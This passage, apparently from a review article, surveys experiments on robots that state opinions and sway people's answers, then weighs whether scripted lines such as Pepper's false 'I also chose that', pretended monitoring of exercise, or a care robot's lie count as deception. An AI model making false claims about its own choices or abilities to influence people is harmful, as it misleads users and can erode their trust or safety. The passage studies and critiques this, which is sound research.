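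The robots also took turns describing other pictures, which gave them different characters. The researchers wanted one to seem value-aware, meaning that it understands human values and prioritizes them in its decisions. This robot said of a picture of a parent and child, "I believe it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you". The other said, "I like the pastel colors of this picture". Both robots expressed opinions, but only the value-aware robot's opinion was about human life. Fourteen of the 17 people correctly identified the robot meant to be value-aware.

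When both robots disagreed with a person, the person switched answers in 15 of 66 cases, or 23% (counts calculated from the published percentages). When only the value-aware robot disagreed, people switched in 3 of 106 cases, and when only the other robot did, in 1 of 98. The difference between the two robots is not significant, but four changed answers are far too few to tell whether people follow the value-aware robot more. When only one robot disagreed, the other agreed with the person, and a single ally also sharply reduces conformity in Asch's test. The experiment therefore does not measure how much influence a value-aware robot would have on its own.

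People rated the value-aware robot as more loyal (4.3 against 3.8 on a six-point scale) and looked at it more than at the other robot while it was describing a picture. They rated the two as equally caring. The main result is also less secure than the p-value below 0.001 makes it look, because the statistical test treated every answer as independent. Each person gave 21 answers, so two or three easily swayed people could account for most of the 15 changes.

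### Arguments, certainty and mistakes

*Sense and Sensibility* reports an experiment in which forty Swedish high-school students sat one at a time with a Furhat robot and judged eight statements about electric circuits true or false. After each student had chosen an answer, the robot stated its own, gave four arguments for it and asked for a final decision. It was right on six of the statements. On the two easiest, it argued for the wrong answer in technical language that referred to Ohm's law. The students had covered the theory in class, and nobody told them during the session which answers were correct.

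The students disagreed with the robot 139 times and adopted its answer 117 of those times (84%). The number of correct answers before and after they heard the robot shows the effect more clearly.

| Robot's position | Answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (six questions) | 240 | 146 (61%) | 229 (95%) |
| Wrong (two questions) | 80 | 45 (56%) | 11 (14%) |

All the students who began with the same wrong answer as the robot kept it, even after hearing four faulty arguments for it. Students resisted the robot in 24% of disagreements when it was wrong and 12% when it was right, but this difference was not significant. Students who knew more about circuits gave way as often as the others. The experiment had no group that read the same arguments on paper or heard them from a teacher, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to the robot.

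The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed. The certain robot said things like "I'm convinced that it's true", spoke faster and looked straight at the student. The uncertain robot said things like "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true", paused and tilted its head. On the four questions where its manner varied, students gave way in 94% of disagreements with the certain robot, 83% with a neutral one and 71% with the uncertain one. The robot therefore kept most of its influence when it hedged, though people who watched clips of the uncertain manner found it only slightly uncertain.

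These percentages correspond to 17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14 disagreements. The gap between certain and uncertain was significant in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions (p = 0.001), but a simple exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.14. Certainty plausibly persuades, but the size of the effect is not well established. The robot was right on all four of these questions, so the experiment did not test whether a robot that sounds unsure would protect students from its mistakes.

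Students who used language models more than average adopted the robot's wrong answers 71% more often than the rest (p = 0.038). The researchers had predicted such a link from an earlier study, which makes it more credible. But they examined about two dozen characteristics, so at least one would probably have reached that level of significance by chance.

The Swedish students had no way of knowing that the robot had misled them, but people who find out that a robot was wrong become more careful. In the card game, participants learned the official answer after every round. After switching to the robots' card and being right, they switched again in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% after being wrong. Of those who followed the robots and were wrong, 56% never followed them again. These percentages are rough because participants switched only about 26 times in total.

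Pepper also lost trust and influence when it made mistakes. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, published in *Science Robotics*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment, in which 50 young men talked with Pepper and made joint decisions with it. The robot sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or insisted on illogical suggestions. Part of the drop in influence was reasonable, because people should ignore illogical suggestions.

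In one experiment, some men met a Pepper robot that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and others met one that stood still. Errors reduced the men's trust in both versions and the robots' influence on them, although designers often assume that a lifelike manner protects a robot's reputation when it makes a mistake. When the animated Pepper made mistakes, the men's oxytocin levels rose, and those with higher levels of the hormone trusted it less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues suggest that people see an animated robot's error as a social offence and a motionless robot's error as a malfunction. The experiment included no women and only one model of robot.

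### Colleague or boss

A robot's influence also depends on its role. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto tested this in 2021 with 32 people, who did memory and attention puzzles with Pepper. In each puzzle, the person guessed, Pepper gave its own answer, and the person then gave a final answer. For half the participants, Saunderson ran the session and presented Pepper as a helper. The other half found Pepper alone in the room and in charge of the experiment.

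The Toronto researchers expected the robot to be more persuasive when it was in charge, as human authorities typically are, but it was less persuasive. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, for both men and women. When it was in charge, it was about 25% persuasive for men and 45% for women. If the researchers divided the sexes evenly, each of these groups had only about eight people, so the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

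Both versions of Pepper spoke in the first person, so the personal phrasing cannot explain the difference. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* includes recordings in which the helper says "I actually think that we're in row 7 and column 1" and the robot in charge says "Personally I counted seven police stations". Saunderson attributes the difference to legitimacy. People accept an authority if they feel they share its goals and trust it to achieve them, and few would feel that way about a machine they had just met.

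But the sessions also differed in other ways. The Pepper in charge reminded people that wrong answers would reduce their winnings, which may have annoyed them. The helper had a human researcher beside it, which may have made it seem more trustworthy. The experiment is therefore better evidence against having a robot threaten people than against having one lead a session.

This result is compatible with the Swedish one, in which a more certain robot was more persuasive, because confidence in an answer is different from power over the listener. The Furhat in Sweden could say that it was convinced and then ask "what do you think?", and it could not punish anyone. A robot coach could likewise state a firm view of which exercise is best and still leave the choice to the patient. The limited evidence so far suggests that this would persuade more people than an order would.

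In an earlier study that Saunderson also described to Popular Science, emotional appeals such as "I'll be happy if you do this" worked better than rational ones such as "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer". Participants recognised that the robot did not have these feelings but were still more likely to help it, which suggests that a robot's statement about itself can influence people even when they do not believe the statement.

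### When machines agree with each other

A robot can also state its view to another machine while a person listens. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises two experiments of this kind. In one, by Kaneko and colleagues, people watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent. This had a larger effect on how much they liked the topic than direct persuasion did. In the other, by Sakai and colleagues, watching two robots reach a consensus affected the confidence of people who had already stated an opinion. One possible explanation is that people have less reason to defend themselves against an argument they only overhear.

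Sasaki and Inaba then ran a much larger experiment, with 480 people in Japan, using text chat instead of robots. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to persuade each person to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. One group talked with this persuader alone. In the other three groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined as a fellow target of persuasion and raised doubts at first. Yuu gave in at the third of five turns in two of these groups and held out to the end in the other. Before the persuasion began, Yuu had a friendly chat with each person in the group where it held out and in one of the two groups where it gave in.

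People whose friendly companion gave in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than people whose companion held out. Compared with people who had no companion, those whose friendly companion gave in changed about 0.27 points more, and those whose companion gave in without a previous chat changed slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Only the companion that held out made a significant difference, reducing the change by 0.36 points. As with Pepper's responses to people's opinions, there is stronger evidence that disagreement has a negative effect than that agreement has a positive one.

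The attitude questions also changed after the conversation. Beforehand, people said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often, or whether, they would like to do these things. The score therefore mixes habits with intentions. This affected all four groups, so it does not undermine the comparisons between them, but it probably exaggerates how much the conversation changed anyone.

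Adding more machines does not always make persuasion more effective. Sasaki and Inaba also cite work by Fujiwara and colleagues, in which having several agents press the same person made people feel more alienated and less likely to be persuaded. A second machine may be more useful as a companion than as another advocate.

Agreement between robots is also weaker evidence than it appears. Two people who reach the same conclusion independently give a listener two reasons to believe it. But one laptop controlled both Furhats in Ghent, and two robots from the same company may run the same software, so a listener who treats their views as independent may be counting one opinion twice.

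### Changed answers and changed attitudes

People seem to adopt a robot's answer mainly when they are unsure of their own and think the robot is likely to be right. This would explain why the same kind of robot could fail to influence people comparing lines, which anyone can do, but succeed with students working on circuits they only half understood. It also explains why a robot's mistakes greatly reduce its influence, but only if people notice them.

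People may change their answers without changing their beliefs. When Asch interviewed his participants afterwards, many knew that they had changed their answers because of the group, or at least that they had begun to doubt their own eyes. The Swedish students adopted the robot's answer in 84% of disagreements, but rated how far it had changed their minds at only 3.4 out of 5 on average. Perhaps some had never been convinced. The questionnaire also implied that the robot had sometimes been wrong, so others may have revised their account of what they had thought. A private test some weeks later could show whether a new belief had lasted, but none of the experiments with lines, cards, pictures or circuits included one.

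Most of these experiments also involved questions that a robot could know more about. Circuits and puzzles have right answers, and even the card game had an official one. Someone who switches to the robot's answer may simply think the robot knows more, which is reasonable if the robot is reliable. Pusceddu and colleagues cite research by Hertz and colleagues (2019) in which people trusted artificial agents more in analytical tasks than in social ones. In Pusceddu and colleagues' own picture task, which had no right answers, people hardly ever switched unless both robots disagreed with them.

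The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to a robot's stance on taste, politics or morals. People have a reason to change their answer if a robot has counted the police stations correctly, but no comparable reason to like pastel colours because a robot likes them.

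## Do people believe that a robot can hold an opinion, and do they want to hear it?

Opinion attribution is the belief that a robot can hold the opinion it states. Someone who hears a robot praise pastel colours may doubt that it likes anything. Similarly, the table-top robot Sota does not eat, so people may not attribute the opinion "The cake is delicious" to it. Roboticists in Osaka have studied this problem for about a decade. In their largest comparison of two robots, people thought the robots could judge about half of the items on a long list, and were more eager to exchange opinions about those items than about the rest.

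People who agree that a robot can judge a cake may believe different things about the robot. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) separates several possibilities. A realist believes that the robot really has the opinion. A fictionalist treats the opinion as part of a story, much as people say that a cartoon bear loves honey. A reductionist thinks that something non-mental makes the statement true, such as a high score for cake in the robot's software. Many researchers follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and assume that people can use beliefs and desires to predict a machine's behaviour without deciding whether it has any. Datteri doubts this, because attributing a belief to a robot seems to mean believing something about the robot. The Osaka questionnaires cannot distinguish realists from fictionalists, so people who answered "yes" may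 not believe that the robot really has an opinion.

### Why designers give robots opinions

Uchida and colleagues are interested in robots that chat, for example to keep older people company. A robot that books seats needs no opinions, but the only goal of a chatting robot is to make the person want to keep talking. They argue that a robot can give linguistically correct replies and still bore people. They also cite Japanese research on human conversation, which found that people state fewer facts and more personal opinions when a conversation is lively. This is only a correlation, and it may be that lively conversation leads people to share opinions, rather than the reverse.

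The other argument is that sharing opinions builds intimacy. According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people grow closer by gradually revealing more about themselves. An opinion reveals a little about whoever gives it, and a robot without opinions has none to offer in return for the user's.

Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025), in *Conversations with Andrea*, put an android in a German museum for six days and logged 4,436 requests from visitors. Small talk and personal questions about the robot were the most common. But most of the 44 visitors they interviewed wanted the robot to provide information about the exhibits in future, so the personal questions may have come mainly from curiosity about a novelty.

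Some evidence from text chatbots suggests that sharing opinions helps. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), people who discussed films with a chatbot felt closer to it when it disclosed emotions than when it disclosed facts, and they found it more competent when it shared opinions or emotions. Both effects were modest, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the published statistics). The chatbot's disclosures could also go too far. One user was surprised when it said that it had also been stuck at home during the coronavirus pandemic.

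### A hundred things a robot might judge

In the 2024 survey by Uchida and colleagues, 95 people rated ERICA and Sota, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 58 who had not known either robot beforehand. In the short videos, the robots said only "I am an android" or "I am a robot". For each of the 100 items, people said whether the robot could judge it, whether they wanted to exchange opinions with the robot about it, and how much it interested them. The researchers did not ask about particular opinions, because somebody who dislikes curry might rate a robot lower for praising it.

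In 5,876 of the 11,600 ratings (51%), people agreed at least slightly that the robot could judge the item. The average rating was below 2 in every field, on a scale from 0 (do not agree) to 3 (extremely agree), and it varied a good deal between fields.

| Field | ERICA can judge it | Sota can judge it | Want to discuss it with ERICA | Want to discuss it with Sota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and computers | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
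| Science | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Politics | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Relationships | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Everyday life | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

ERICA's human appearance seems to have led people to give it more credit than the other robot on relationships and everyday life, but not on science or politics. People were also fairly willing to discuss relationships with ERICA, although they doubted that it could judge such matters. They had little wish to discuss politics with either robot. There is little other evidence on how people feel about a robot's views on contested matters.

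People tended to want to exchange opinions more when they were interested in the subject and when they believed the robot could hold an opinion on it. This belief accounted for about 10% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and interest for about 4% (calculated from the published statistics). Uchida, Minato and Ishiguro (2019), in *The Relationship between Dialogue Motivation and Attribution of Subjective Opinions*, found the same two influences in an earlier survey that covered only an android.

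The evidence linking attribution to motivation is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The statistical test treated the 11,600 ratings as independent, but they came from 58 people. Some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question, and that alone would make the two sets of answers rise and fall together. The researchers also didn't vary attribution experimentally, so people may credit ERICA with more judgement because they like the idea of chatting with it.

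### A robot that seems to taste

Sakamoto and colleagues studied what makes people credit a robot with judgement. They divided 389 people into four groups of 96 to 98. Each group saw either the android Geminoid F or the small robot Sota, with either an AI or a remote human operator in control. After a short video greeting, people rated how well the robot could understand 90 things, such as "the enjoyment of food", and how far it had each of the five senses.

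In all four cases, people who thought the robot had better senses also thought it understood more. This was true of sight and hearing, which many robots have, and of taste, smell and touch, which few do. For the AI-controlled Sota, people who rated their own understanding higher also tended to rate the robot's higher, but this was only marginally significant.

The finding fits the example of the cake, since a robot that cannot taste has little basis for calling anything delicious. But the researchers averaged the ratings over all the topics, so they could not check whether people who believed the robot could taste found its opinions about food in particular more believable. A general impression that the robot is advanced would raise both sets of ratings. The question was also ambiguous, because a robot could understand that people enjoy food without enjoying any itself. A human operator speaking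 through the robot can taste cake, which might make the opinion more believable, but Sakamoto and colleagues did not compare the four cases.

People also seem reluctant to credit robots with feelings when they explain a robot's behaviour, though an opinion such as "The cake is delicious" requires something close to a feeling. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), participants mostly referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very rarely to its feelings or choices.

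### Hearing it in conversation

*From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a conversation, which neither Osaka survey did, but with a factory-style robot arm whose main purpose was physical work. Fifty people sorted pipe fittings beside the arm for about 17 minutes while it chatted with them using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One version revealed something about itself in 46% of its utterances and the other in 17%. The more open version drew on invented experiences, including conversations with other people.

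The openness backfired. People revealed less about themselves to the more open robot and rated their teamwork with it about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. One participant said in an interview that they had ignored the robot's questions about hobbies and colours because "I know it doesn't have a favorite color". That participant had met the less open version, so even a little small talk can strike somebody as insincere.

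Another participant stopped talking because they expected the robot to tell the next worker what they had said. The result may therefore reflect a dislike of gossip more than a dislike of robots with personal lives. It is also fragile, because the researchers used an automatic procedure to choose which personal characteristics to adjust for. That procedure tends to make p-values too small, and the main p-values were only between 0.01 and 0.05.

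Some people may prefer a robot that talks less. Hirano, Ogura and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic utterance style to promote conversation with older people in Japan*, found that older people spoke more to a robot that mainly listened than to one that mainly talked, and felt more positive about it. A robot that gives many opinions has less time to listen, though this study did not test the effect of opinions.

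### Making the opinion believable

Uchida and colleagues argue against having robots avoid subjects that people think robots cannot judge, because people often chat about such subjects, like the taste of coffee, and the robots would have little to say. They conclude that designers must get people to imagine that the robot can judge the subject. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, all of which make the robot's opinion easier to believe without making it truer.

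The simplest way to make an android's opinions sound more natural is to change the order of its sentences. Uchida, Minato and Ishiguro (2018), in *Dialogue Strategy to Reduce Unnaturalness of Subjective Opinions of Conversational Androids*, suspected that these opinions sound odd because listeners do not know how the android could have formed them. An android sounded significantly more natural when it gave the background before the opinion than when it gave the opinion first. The order made no difference for a human speaker, presumably because listeners can supply a person's background themselves.

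Mitsuno, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Agreebot introduction dialogue in human–robot interaction*, studied robots that talk about things they cannot do, such as eating and travelling. People accepted a robot's opinion more readily when it mentioned other robots that shared it, even though those robots cannot eat or travel either.

In *Pseudo-eating behavior of service robot to improve the trustworthiness of product recommendations*, Okafuji, Ishikawa and colleagues (2024) had a robot mime eating the food it was talking about, which made its statements about the food more credible. This agrees with the survey finding about the senses, because the mime suggests that the robot can taste.

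In *Robot-on-Robot Gossiping to Improve Sense of Human-Robot Conversation*, Mitsuno, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro (2020) tested another technique, meant to soften the disagreements that a robot with consistent opinions cannot avoid. They had 25 students talk about food with CommU, a childlike robot 30 centimetres tall with fixed tastes. If a student liked cake and the robot did not, the robot said so and added "Oh, but don't worry". In one of each student's two conversations, it then said that another robot had told it that he liked cake, "same as you".

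The extra sentence raised the students' ratings of the robot's agency, meaning its capacity for memory, morality and self-control, from 2.96 to 3.41 (p = 0.008). Asked which of the two conversations made them more inclined to talk to the robot again, 19 of the 25 students chose the one with the extra sentence (a count calculated from the published statistics), but their ratings of that inclination hardly differed. Their belief that the robot could judge the taste of food did not change significantly (3.60 against 3.24, p = 0.43). There is therefore no good evidence that the technique made the robot's opinion more believable, although it did make disagreement more pleasant.

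Even the preference for the extra sentence may only reflect how oddly the robot's remark about cake ended in the other conversation, where it told students not to worry but gave no reason. A fairer comparison would have left out the reassurance altogether or followed it with something that did not involve another robot.

Designers could instead choose opinions that a robot could plausibly form, such as a judgment about what somebody cares about based on what they have just said, which requires no sense of taste. *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) describes a version of the android Geminoid F that asked people about their hobbies, used a language model to infer their values, and offered its conclusion as a question or as its own opinion. The system made the android seem more intelligent and lifelike,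 and it gave people new insights into their own values.

### How often should a robot disagree?

A robot that agrees with everything may not seem to have any opinions. *A Balance of Agreement/Disagreement Ratio to Build Users' Motivation for Conversation* (Uchida, Minato and Ishiguro, 2016) tested this with three videos of the robot ERICA talking to a person about eight topics, such as city or country life and novels or manga. ERICA agreed with the person on half, three-quarters or all of the topics, depending on the video. The researchers expected the robot to seem most independent at 50%, where its answers are hardest to predict, and most likeable at 100%, so the best ratio for conversation would lie in between.

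Fourteen people aged 19 to 26 compared the videos two at a time. They said which ERICA they would rather have as a friend, which was speaking with a will of its own, and which they would rather talk to. The table shows the scores, where zero is the average of the three versions.

| ERICA agreed on | Friend | Will of its own | Wish to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of topics | −0.45 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
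| 75% of topics | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 100% of topics | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

People found the robot that agreed half the time significantly less attractive as a friend than the other two versions. The version that always agreed seemed to have much less will of its own. As predicted, people most wanted to talk to the version that agreed 75% of the time, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.31). In interviews, some people did not want to talk to a robot that agreed with everything, while others did not want one that readily contradicted people. If that split is real, no single rate of agreement will suit everyone.

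ERICA also smiled when it agreed and looked puzzled when it disagreed, so part of the difference in friendliness may come from its facial expressions. Still, the result suggests that preference mirroring has a drawback the wrist-turn experiment could not have detected. Pepper said "I also chose" three times in a row there, but nobody asked participants whether they thought the robot had a mind of its own.

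### "I think" against plain fact

Van Maris and colleagues asked whether people respond differently to a robot that talks as if it had a personal stance. They worried, on ethical grounds, that a robot misrepresenting its inner state might give people a false idea of its abilities and lead them to trust it too much, and they wanted to know whether this happens in practice. They predicted no significant differences because they had found none in their earlier work on a robot's non-verbal emotions.

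Thirty people said what they liked and disliked on an invented lunch menu for one week. Pepper then took them through the next week's menu. For each day, it mentioned dishes they would like or dislike, listed the full menu, asked what they would pick, and commented on their choice. The personal version said "I think" and used phrases such as "I am sorry to let you know they are serving chicken", while the impersonal version said that chicken was on the menu and that the person did not like it. Both groups filled in questionnaires about their impression of the robot, their acceptance of it and their mood.

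None of these measures differed significantly between the groups. Overall, negative feelings fell during the session, probably because people relaxed once they knew what the experiment involved. Van Maris and colleagues say the main result could mean that personal language is pointless, in which case designers should use it as little as possible to avoid raising false expectations, or that it is harmless.

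The experiment was too small to support either. With 15 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 0.37 standard deviations. A difference must exceed roughly 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, and an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if that effect is at least about 1.06 standard deviations. If personal language had the same modest effect as in the chatbot study of films, the chance of detecting it would be only about one in six, and detecting it reliably would take around 120 people per group. Even if the two groups had given Pepper identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from −0.75 to 0.75 standard deviations.

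The two scripts were also very similar. Both versions of Pepper remembered people's tastes, and neither claimed to have eaten anything. The comment on fish was about health, and people may find it easier to believe that a robot can judge whether fish is healthy than how salmon tastes. The participants were also fairly familiar with robotics (3.9 out of 5 on average), so they may have been unusually hard to mislead. Having the robot tell less experienced people how much it had enjoyed the salmon would have tested the ethical concern better.

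The experiment did not measure persuasion either. Pepper praised the fish only after the person had picked it, so the comment could not have affected that choice, and the researchers did not analyse whether it affected the choices for later days. They also did not ask people whether they believed Pepper had any opinion about fish. To find out whether "I think" is harmless, an experimenter would have to have Pepper comment before people chose, record what they picked, and ask them afterwards whose opinion they thought they had heard.

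## Is a robot deceiving you when it says "I think" or "I also chose that"?

Deception is speech or design that leads a person to a false belief. When a robot gives an opinion, the false belief is mainly about the robot's inner states, history or abilities. "I also chose that" is more deceptive than "I think" because it reports a choice that never happened. Whether "I think" deceives anyone depends largely on how the listener takes it. Philosophers disagree about when it is wrong for a robot to say such things, but in the wrist-turn experiment, few of the people who heard Pepper claim similarity or goodwill found the claim unacceptable.

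### What each sentence could make someone believe

"I also chose outdoors" could lead people to believe, falsely, that Pepper has tastes in exercise. It could also give them the false belief that Pepper had settled on its answer beforehand, so the match revealed something they had in common. Even someone who is sure that robots have no tastes may hold this second belief, supposing that the manufacturer gave Pepper a fixed list of answers and that their own answer happened to match.

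When a robot says "I think eating fish is good for you", the claim about fish is reasonable, but "I think" could suggest that the robot has weighed the evidence, when a researcher wrote the line in advance. People also say "I think" when they are not quite certain, as in "I think the shop closes at six", and a diner who hears it that way forms no false belief about the robot's mind. "I also chose that" is harder to interpret harmlessly, unless the listener treats the whole conversation as a game.

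### Intention, false belief and harm

People lie when they say something they believe to be false, even if nobody believes them, but they deceive only if somebody does. "I also chose outdoors" was untrue every time Pepper said it, but it deceived only those who believed it.

Many philosophers also think deception requires an intention to create the false belief. Pepper has no intentions, so any intention must belong to the people who design it or write its lines. The researchers who wrote "I also chose" wanted Pepper to seem similar to the listener, and they knew it had made no choice. A designer who adds "I think" may only want the robot to sound natural.

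The British robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception does not require intent. An edible butterfly with the markings of an inedible one deceives birds without intending to. Some people in dementia care come to believe that a doll made as a child's toy is a real baby, and even give up their bed for it. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it cares about them, even if its makers did not intend it to. The makers still bear some responsibility if they should have foreseen the mistake.

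The Sharkeys consider deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. They worry that robots will replace human company and care, and that people will trust robots with decisions that robots are not fit to make. They do not object to harmless illusions, such as those a robot creates in a show. On this view, "I also chose outdoors" is acceptable if it only gets a healthy adult to turn their wrist a few more times, but wrong if it leads a patient to trust the robot over a physiotherapist and get hurt.

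Robot opinions are difficult to judge by their effects, because harm may take months to appear and most of the experiments last minutes. Judged this way, a lie that makes people exercise more might also count as good. Robert and Linda Sparrow, who wrote about robots in the care of older people, would not accept that. They hold that "We have a duty to see the world as it is", so in their view even a comforting illusion is a minor moral failure.

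### Is anybody fooled?

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh quotes the Sparrows and disagrees with them. He divides the charge of deception into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. In reply to the first, he says that robots have no intentions and that designers usually just want communication to go smoothly. He adds that even a deliberate illusion can be innocent, as when film-makers show talking bears to young children.

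Coeckelbergh responds to the charge that robots' emotions are unreal by asking what a real emotion would be. If it must arise in a living body, then robots' emotions are unreal, but so are those of computer game characters, and people respond to them happily. If it must express a true inner self, the critics are relying on a modern, Romantic idea that many traditions have done without. He answers the charge of pretending by arguing that people only ever know things as they appear. A robot may appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to treat the first appearance as the real one. He adds that philosophers who tell contented users their experience is an illusion are being paternalistic and need to justify that.

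These replies are a better defense of "I think" than of "I also chose that". Whether a robot thinks may depend on what one means by thinking. But Pepper had not, from any point of view, picked an answer before it heard the listener's. Coeckelbergh himself advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that seem deceptive, at least until values change.

In a later article, *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017), he compares the illusions of talking machines to stage magic, which audiences enjoy while knowing that it is a trick. Defenders of talking robots often make a similar point, that nobody mistakes an obvious machine for a person. That is a good answer to the worry that "I think" will make people believe a robot has a mind. It is a weaker defence of "I also chose that", because knowing that Pepper is a machine does not tell anyone how it picks its answers.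 Also, unlike a magician's audience, who come to see tricks, the people in Bristol had come to exercise with a robot.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the false signal is about. External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads patients about their health. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability or inner state that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

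"I think" would be superficial state deception, which Danaher argues is usually not deception at all. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people have to judge whether a partner loves them from how the partner behaves. He thinks people should judge robots by the same kind of evidence, a position he calls ethical behaviourism. The position concerns only what people are justified in believing, and leaves open what minds really are. The behaviour has to be rich and consistent. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but being able to describe what somebody was wearing would count as evidence.

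Pepper would fail this test, because it tells one person that it chose outdoors and the next that it chose indoors. A single listener can't notice this, because mirroring hides the rule that makes Pepper agree with every answer. "I also chose that" therefore has something in common with hidden state deception, which Danaher considers the most serious kind. He regards it as betrayal when a robot that has built a close relationship with its user hides something that works against the user's interests. A few minutes of wrist turns with a robot hardly create such a relationship, but months of exercising with one at home might.

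In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested whether other people see these distinctions. They gave each of 498 people one of three stories and asked whether the robot was deceptive and how much they approved of it, from −100 to 100.

| Story | Danaher's category | "Deceptive" | Mean approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | External | 93 of 169 (55%) | 22.7 |
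| A cleaning robot films a guest without their knowledge | Hidden | 117 of 161 (73%) | −74.6 |
| A robot in a shop says it will feel sore after moving a couch | Superficial | 92 of 166 (55%) | −39.3 |

People agreed with Danaher that concealment is worst, but most also thought it deceptive for the robot to say it was sore. This does not refute him, since his claim is about how people ought to judge. The story also stated that the robot could not have feelings, and the robot's complaint led a worried colleague to find someone else to move the couch. People may have disapproved of that result more than of the false claim to be sore. Saying "I also chose outdoors" does not cause anyone comparable trouble.

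### Can a machine assert anything?

To lie, a speaker has to assert something, which roughly means presenting it as true and being answerable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can do this. One common proposal is that machines make proxy assertions on behalf of the people who design or deploy them, as a spokesperson does for a company. This works for "I think eating fish is good for you", because the person who wrote the line can defend it with evidence, but not for "I also chose outdoors". No designer chose outdoors for one listener and indoors for the next, so the sentence is false whoever "I" refers to.

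*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a more general problem with passing responsibility to a machine's owner. The commitments people make in speech hold between particular speakers. If a friend falsely claims to share your preference, you can demand an explanation from that friend. If a robot makes the same false claim, an explanation from its manufacturer is a poor substitute.

Other philosophers treat the machine itself as a speaker to some degree. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that language-generating systems can author original messages and simulate a speaker's meaning, but he leaves open who is ultimately responsible for those messages. Freiman and Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018), allow that devices can assert under some conditions, though only from a script and within a fixed context, as Pepper did. Williams and Bayne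 (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both the proxy view and the view that a chatbot's assertions are a kind of fiction. They look at how the ability to assert develops and classify chatbots as "proto-assertors", which fall short of full assertion.

In his talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, the philosopher Neri Marsili suggests that the disagreement comes from different ideas of what asserting requires, and that machines meet some of these requirements better than others. On one strict account, a speaker asserts something only if listeners can penalize the speaker. Pepper would then assert nothing, because it loses nothing when a patient catches it saying something false.

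This debate affects whether a robot can lie and who should answer for what it says. It does not settle whether the listener has been deceived, because something can deceive without asserting anything, as a butterfly can.

### What the exercise participants said

*Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) reports whether the people who did the wrist turns thought Pepper was deceptive. After the exercise, participants read a short explanation of why a robot's behaviour might count as deceptive, then said whether Pepper was deceptive and unacceptable, deceptive but acceptable, or not deceptive, or that they were not sure. All 92 also gave a short interview about their answers.

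Most people said Pepper was either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable. Only 3 of the 52 people in the similarity and goodwill groups found its behaviour unacceptable, though with so few people the true share could be between about 2% and 16%. The similarity group seemed surer than the goodwill group that there was some deception, which makes sense because claiming to have made a choice is more specific than being friendly.

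Pepper mainly gave the control group plain facts. Of the 24 people in that group, 14 said Pepper was not deceptive, but nine called it deceptive and acceptable. The explanation may have led those nine to see deception they would not have noticed by themselves. It also means the answers show what people thought on reflection, not what they believed while Pepper was talking.

Those who saw no deception typically said that Pepper was obviously a robot, or that it was only following its program. One person in the similarity group found Pepper somewhat deceptive because it was pre-programmed, "but I expect that". A hidden operator was actually controlling Pepper's replies. Unless the researchers had already told them this, participants could feel sure that nobody had deceived them while being wrong about who was listening.

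The few participants who rejected Pepper's social behaviour objected more to its pretended monitoring than to its pretended agreement. Pepper commented on their exercise as though it were watching closely, but it could not judge how well they moved. One person who called the behaviour unacceptable complained that "when I do the exercise wrong you don't tell me it's wrong". This is a practical problem because a patient who believes a robot is checking their movements may repeat a harmful one.

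All the participants were non-vulnerable adults. Winkle and colleagues conclude that the risk of deception is fairly low for the general population, but they do not extend that conclusion to everyone.

### Four levels of pretending to be human

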